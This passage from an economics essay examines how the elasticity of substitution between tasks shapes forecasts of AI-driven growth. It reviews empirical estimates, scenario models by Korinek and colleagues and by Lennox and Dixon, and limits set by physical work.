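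However, the 3.3-fold gain in the spending example with σ = 0.5 would add about 8 percent a year if spread over 15 years, and almost 13 percent a year over ten. Both are well above the 4 to 5 percent baseline. An elasticity of 0.2 reduces the gain to 2.3-fold, which is still 5.7 percent a year over 15 years. Low substitutability alone therefore does not justify the baseline if AI makes half of the economy's work a hundred times cheaper within 15 years.

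Moll and Imas answer that the economy will take much longer to absorb what AI can do. They expect the effects to come with "long and variable lags," a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman on monetary policy. The 3.3-fold gain, spread over 30 years, adds only about 4 percent a year. Their argument therefore depends on slow adoption as well as complementary tasks.

They have also bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. That limit is far above their baseline. They would still win if growth reached 12 percent in 2032, even though they consider growth that fast extremely unlikely.

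## What the evidence says about the elasticity and how much depends on it

Economists on both sides of the argument treat tasks as gross complements, but they disagree about how strongly tasks complement each other. *GATE* uses a default elasticity of 0.61, while Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3, and neither value comes from data on AI. If machines do 90 percent of tasks and workers stay in their old ones, effective work can grow at most 35-fold at an elasticity of 0.61 and 2.7-fold at 0.3.

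### What economists have estimated

Most of the evidence concerns capital and labor. Researchers typically estimate the elasticity from how much more machinery per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. The range of 0.45 to 0.87 behind *GATE*'s default comes from more than 2,400 such estimates, which Knoblach and co-authors collected from 77 studies of the US economy. The estimates vary widely, partly because machines improve while wages rise, so researchers have to decide how much of the increase in machinery is a response to wages and how much is a response to better machines.

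In *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval compared US manufacturing plants in areas with different wages. They estimated how much a single plant substitutes machines for workers, then added the effect of customers switching to plants that rely more on machines when wages rise. Their combined estimate of the elasticity between capital and labor in US manufacturing is about 0.5 to 0.7.

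Estimates of the elasticity between occupations are closer to the elasticity between tasks. Anders Humlum (2019) studied Danish firms that adopted industrial robots and found an elasticity near 0.5 between three broad groups of occupations. Kording and Marinescu cite an estimate of 0.9 across occupations by Maarten Goos and co-authors (2014). Ariel Burstein, Eduardo Morales and Jonathan Vogel (2019), who studied US workers and occupations as computers spread, estimated an elasticity above 1. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they don't settle whether the inputs are gross complements or gross substitutes.

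Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers group jobs. Bookkeepers and accountants can replace one another more easily than office workers and builders can. Each occupation also includes many tasks, so a firm that hires fewer bookkeepers may have its accountants keep the books. The elasticity between the two occupations would then be high even if bookkeeping itself were indispensable.

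None of these studies measures substitution between AI and people. The capital-labor studies combine computers with trucks and buildings, while the occupational studies compare one group of workers with another. All of them use data from before the spread of generative AI.

### Estimates that involve AI

Recent models of AI still borrow their elasticities from this older work. Kording and Marinescu needed an elasticity between intelligence work, which can be done remotely, and physical work. They found no direct measurement, so they used 0.6, the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range, reasoning that capital resembles physical work and labor resembles intelligence work. For the elasticity among intelligence tasks, they used 2.2, an estimate for similar traded goods.

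*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models substitution between imported AI and formally employed workers in Latin America. Cheaper AI creates formal jobs if the two are gross complements and weakens demand for formal workers if they are gross substitutes. The paper simulates both cases but does not estimate which is correct.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) come closer to a direct estimate. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and estimated the elasticity between computing power and researchers. In their basic specification it is about 2.6, so more researchers can readily make up for a shortage of computing power. Their other specification allows for the possibility that useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the latest models, and so need more computing power over time. The estimate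 then falls to about zero.

The choice between these specifications matters for forecasts of AI progress because, if the elasticity is near zero, millions of digital researchers would soon run out of computing power for their experiments. But data from four companies over 11 years provide little basis for choosing between them. Even a precise estimate would measure how easily computing power for experiments can substitute for researchers, not how easily AI can.

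Workplace trials do not estimate the elasticity directly either. In one trial that Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite, an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15 percent. This shows how much cheaper AI makes a task but not how buyers respond to the lower price. A direct estimate would have to track the relative price of AI work and how much of it firms buy. It would also have to separate greater use of AI on tasks it already does from the transfer of new tasks to AI, because both increase when AI improves.

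### From small price changes to enormous ones

Even a good estimate from past data may be a poor guide to an economy in which machines do most tasks. If one input becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to another, buyers increase their relative use of the other input by about 5 percent when the elasticity is 0.5 and by about 7 percent when it is 0.7, a difference that is hard to detect in noisy data. If the relative price changes a hundredfold, the increases are 10-fold and about 25-fold.

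This calculation also assumes that the elasticity stays constant, which no one can test at prices that have never occurred. Kording and Marinescu think substitution between automated and remaining tasks will probably become harder as automation advances, especially if people keep a strong advantage in the last few tasks. But over time, firms can redesign products and workplaces to need less of whatever is scarce. For example, a restaurant that cannot replace its waiters with software can switch to counter service. These effects work in opposite directions, so today's estimates could be too high or too low.

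### Different growth with the same elasticity

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test of how much the elasticity matters. It fixes the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, a value that traces back to Humlum's estimate, and describes three possible US economies in 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
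|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Adoption on those tasks | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity on work done with AI, as a multiple | 1.35 | 1.57 | 2.2 |
| Share of AI work that is fully automated | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6 percent | 8.3 percent | 32.4 percent |
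| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |

The scenarios also differ in how easily displaced workers find jobs in other occupations. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work done with AI, which rises from 4 percent in the modest scenario to 12 and 30 percent in the others. Here, work means everything people did before AI, weighted by pay. By Hulten's theorem, the approximate gain in TFP in the extreme scenario is

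0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.144

where 0.6 is labor's initial share of income and 0.80 is the natural logarithm of the 2.2-fold productivity gain. The same product is only 0.007 in the modest scenario. The elasticity does not appear in it.

GDP rises more than TFP because automation also leads firms to buy more equipment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The 15.4 percent growth rate occurs during a period of rapid adoption. Adoption cannot keep adding to growth forever because the model limits AI to cognitive work, which is about 62 percent of the work people do.

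The three economies start from almost the same point in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. Differences in opinion about AI produce a similar range of outcomes. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran the answers of those who completed the relevant questions through the model. For the middle half of these respondents, GDP in 2030 is between 3 and 19 percent above the path without AI, again with an elasticity of 0.5 for every respondent.

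Unusually, the model applies the elasticity to individual pieces of work. Reviewing one contract with AI does not remove the need to review the next, so AI and human reviews of different contracts are gross complements. Slow adoption therefore creates bottlenecks even within a task that AI can already do. The model may overstate these bottlenecks where customers can easily switch to a firm that uses AI.

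### Changing the elasticity in the extreme scenario

Korinek and colleagues do not report results for other elasticities, but their closed-form solution makes the test possible. The following is a new calculation, which keeps the extreme scenario's other inputs and assumes full employment and free movement between jobs. It also leaves out the small effect of AI on research. With those inputs, the solution becomes

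s = 1 − [0.4 + 0.162 × e^(−0.8(1−σ))] × e^((1−σ)r)

n = −ln(1 − 0.3 × [1 − 0.1 × e^(−0.8(1−σ))])

ln Y = [ln(s/0.6) + n]/(1 − σ) − ln(s/0.6)

Here s is labor's share of income, n is the logarithm of the rise in employment in jobs that AI does not affect, and Y is output as a multiple of its level without AI. The remaining unknown, r, is the logarithm of the rise in the rental price of capital. Because the model's capital stock grows by about 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in that price, r must satisfy

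3r = ln((1 − s)/0.4) + ln Y − r

At σ = 0.5, these equations give r = 0.171, s = 0.446 and Y = 1.433, so output is 43 percent above the path without AI. The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities and for a case where AI makes the same 30 percent of work a hundred times cheaper. The fully automated part of that work initially accounts for 16 percent of all spending.

| σ between tasks | Output gain, AI work 2.2 times cheaper | Automated work's share of spending | Output gain, AI work 100 times cheaper | Automated work's share of spending |
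|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41 percent | 10 percent | 53 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 0.5 | 43 percent | 12 percent | 83 percent | 2 percent |
| 0.9 | 48 percent | 15 percent | 252 percent | 11 percent |

In the original scenario, raising the elasticity from a very low value to almost the dividing line of 1 adds only seven percentage points to output. AI does less than a third of the work and cuts the cost of that work by slightly more than half, so buyers have only a modest reason to change what they buy. Even at σ = 0.2, automated work keeps most of its share of spending, and its lower cost still matters to the economy.

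The elasticity matters much more when AI work is a hundred times cheaper. At σ = 0.2, automated work then makes up almost none of total spending, and making it free would add almost nothing more to output. At σ = 0.9, buyers use so much more of it that it keeps about two-thirds of its original share of spending.

The difference is even greater if the elasticity is above 1, as Burstein, Morales and Vogel's estimate would suggest. At σ = 1.5, output rises by about 60 percent in the original scenario. If AI work is a hundred times cheaper, the equations imply an economy about 270 times as large, which would require about 120 times as much capital. No country could build that much by 2030, so the supply of capital would limit growth long before the elasticity did.

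Other inputs matter more than the elasticity in the original scenario. At σ = 0.5, the output gain falls from 43 to 24 percent if only half of AI work is fully automated and people gain one new task for every two they lose, as in the modest scenario. The published gain of 32.4 percent is also below 43 percent because many displaced workers are unemployed or slow to change occupations. In the published results, the gain ranges from 21 to 43 percent depending on how readily the economy supplies capital.

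The elasticity has a more direct effect on who keeps their job. When AI helps a worker do a task faster, the task becomes cheaper and buyers want more of it. At σ = 0.5, the extra demand uses about half of the labor saved, and the rest becomes available for other work. If σ were above 1, the extra demand would require more labor than AI saved, and employment in tasks where AI assists people could grow. According to Anthropic's public guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, some outside reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

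The effect of σ is small in this test, but the model stops at 2030 and assumes no rapid progress in robotics. It includes some faster research, but that research does not improve AI or automate more tasks, so in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in AI, says its own economics team built the model.

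### A similar result for Australia

A model without that connection leads to a similar conclusion about the elasticity. In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, Lennox and Dixon (2026) simulate the Australian economy with 45 industries and 97 occupations. For each task, a firm chooses the cheapest of three methods: a worker alone, a worker helped by AI, or equipment run by AI. In the main simulation, workers use AI on 47 percent of tasks, AI-run equipment takes over 9 percent, and GDP is eventually 29.8 percent higher. If that increase takes 20 years, it adds about 1.3 percentage points a year to growth.

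Raising the elasticities between tasks and between capital and tasks from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the GDP gain by only 2.6 percentage points. Across all the tests, the gain ranges from 18.3 to 45.9 percent. The most important assumption is how many tasks have exceptionally large productivity gains. The GDP gain more than doubles if there are many such tasks instead of few.

The total gain from AI is also smaller if AI is best at helping people with the same tasks that it is best at automating, because firms can use only one of the two methods on each task. If the methods suit different tasks, firms can benefit from both.

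Lennox and Dixon never raise the elasticity above 1, and 44 percent of tasks in their main simulation do not use AI. They rely on language models' ratings of which tasks AI could assist or automate, and no one has systematically checked those ratings against actual adoption. Their result is good evidence that the elasticity matters little for partial automation with moderate gains, but it does not extend to an economy where most work costs almost nothing.

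### When intelligence becomes abundant

Kording and Marinescu consider an economy in which AI eventually does all intelligence work. Physical work then becomes the bottleneck, because better instructions can make a builder or a machine more efficient only up to a point. They call this intelligence saturation.

The level at which output saturates depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical work. About 30 percent of US workers have jobs that require the use of their feet or legs. If physical work also accounts for 30 percent of spending and its amount stays fixed, the ceiling formula for workers who stay in their old tasks applies with f = 0.7. Output can then reach at most 3.3 times its starting level at σ = 0.5 and 6.1 times at σ = 0.6, the value that Kording and Marinescu borrowed from manufacturing. At σ = 0.9, the highest value below 1 that they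 tested, the ceiling is about 50,000 times the starting level, too high to matter much in practice. Intelligence and physical work are gross complements at all three values, so we can infer little about how soon the limit would matter just from knowing that σ is below 1.

Physical work would not stay fixed, because displaced workers could move into it and a richer economy could build more machines. Once intelligence work is saturated, output can grow only as fast as physical work does, for any σ below 1. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of using AI for a given task has been halving about every six months. The price of the average industrial robot fell much more slowly, from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 over 30 years, or roughly 5 percent a year. If robot prices keep falling that slowly, physical work will limit growth even when intelligence is almost free.
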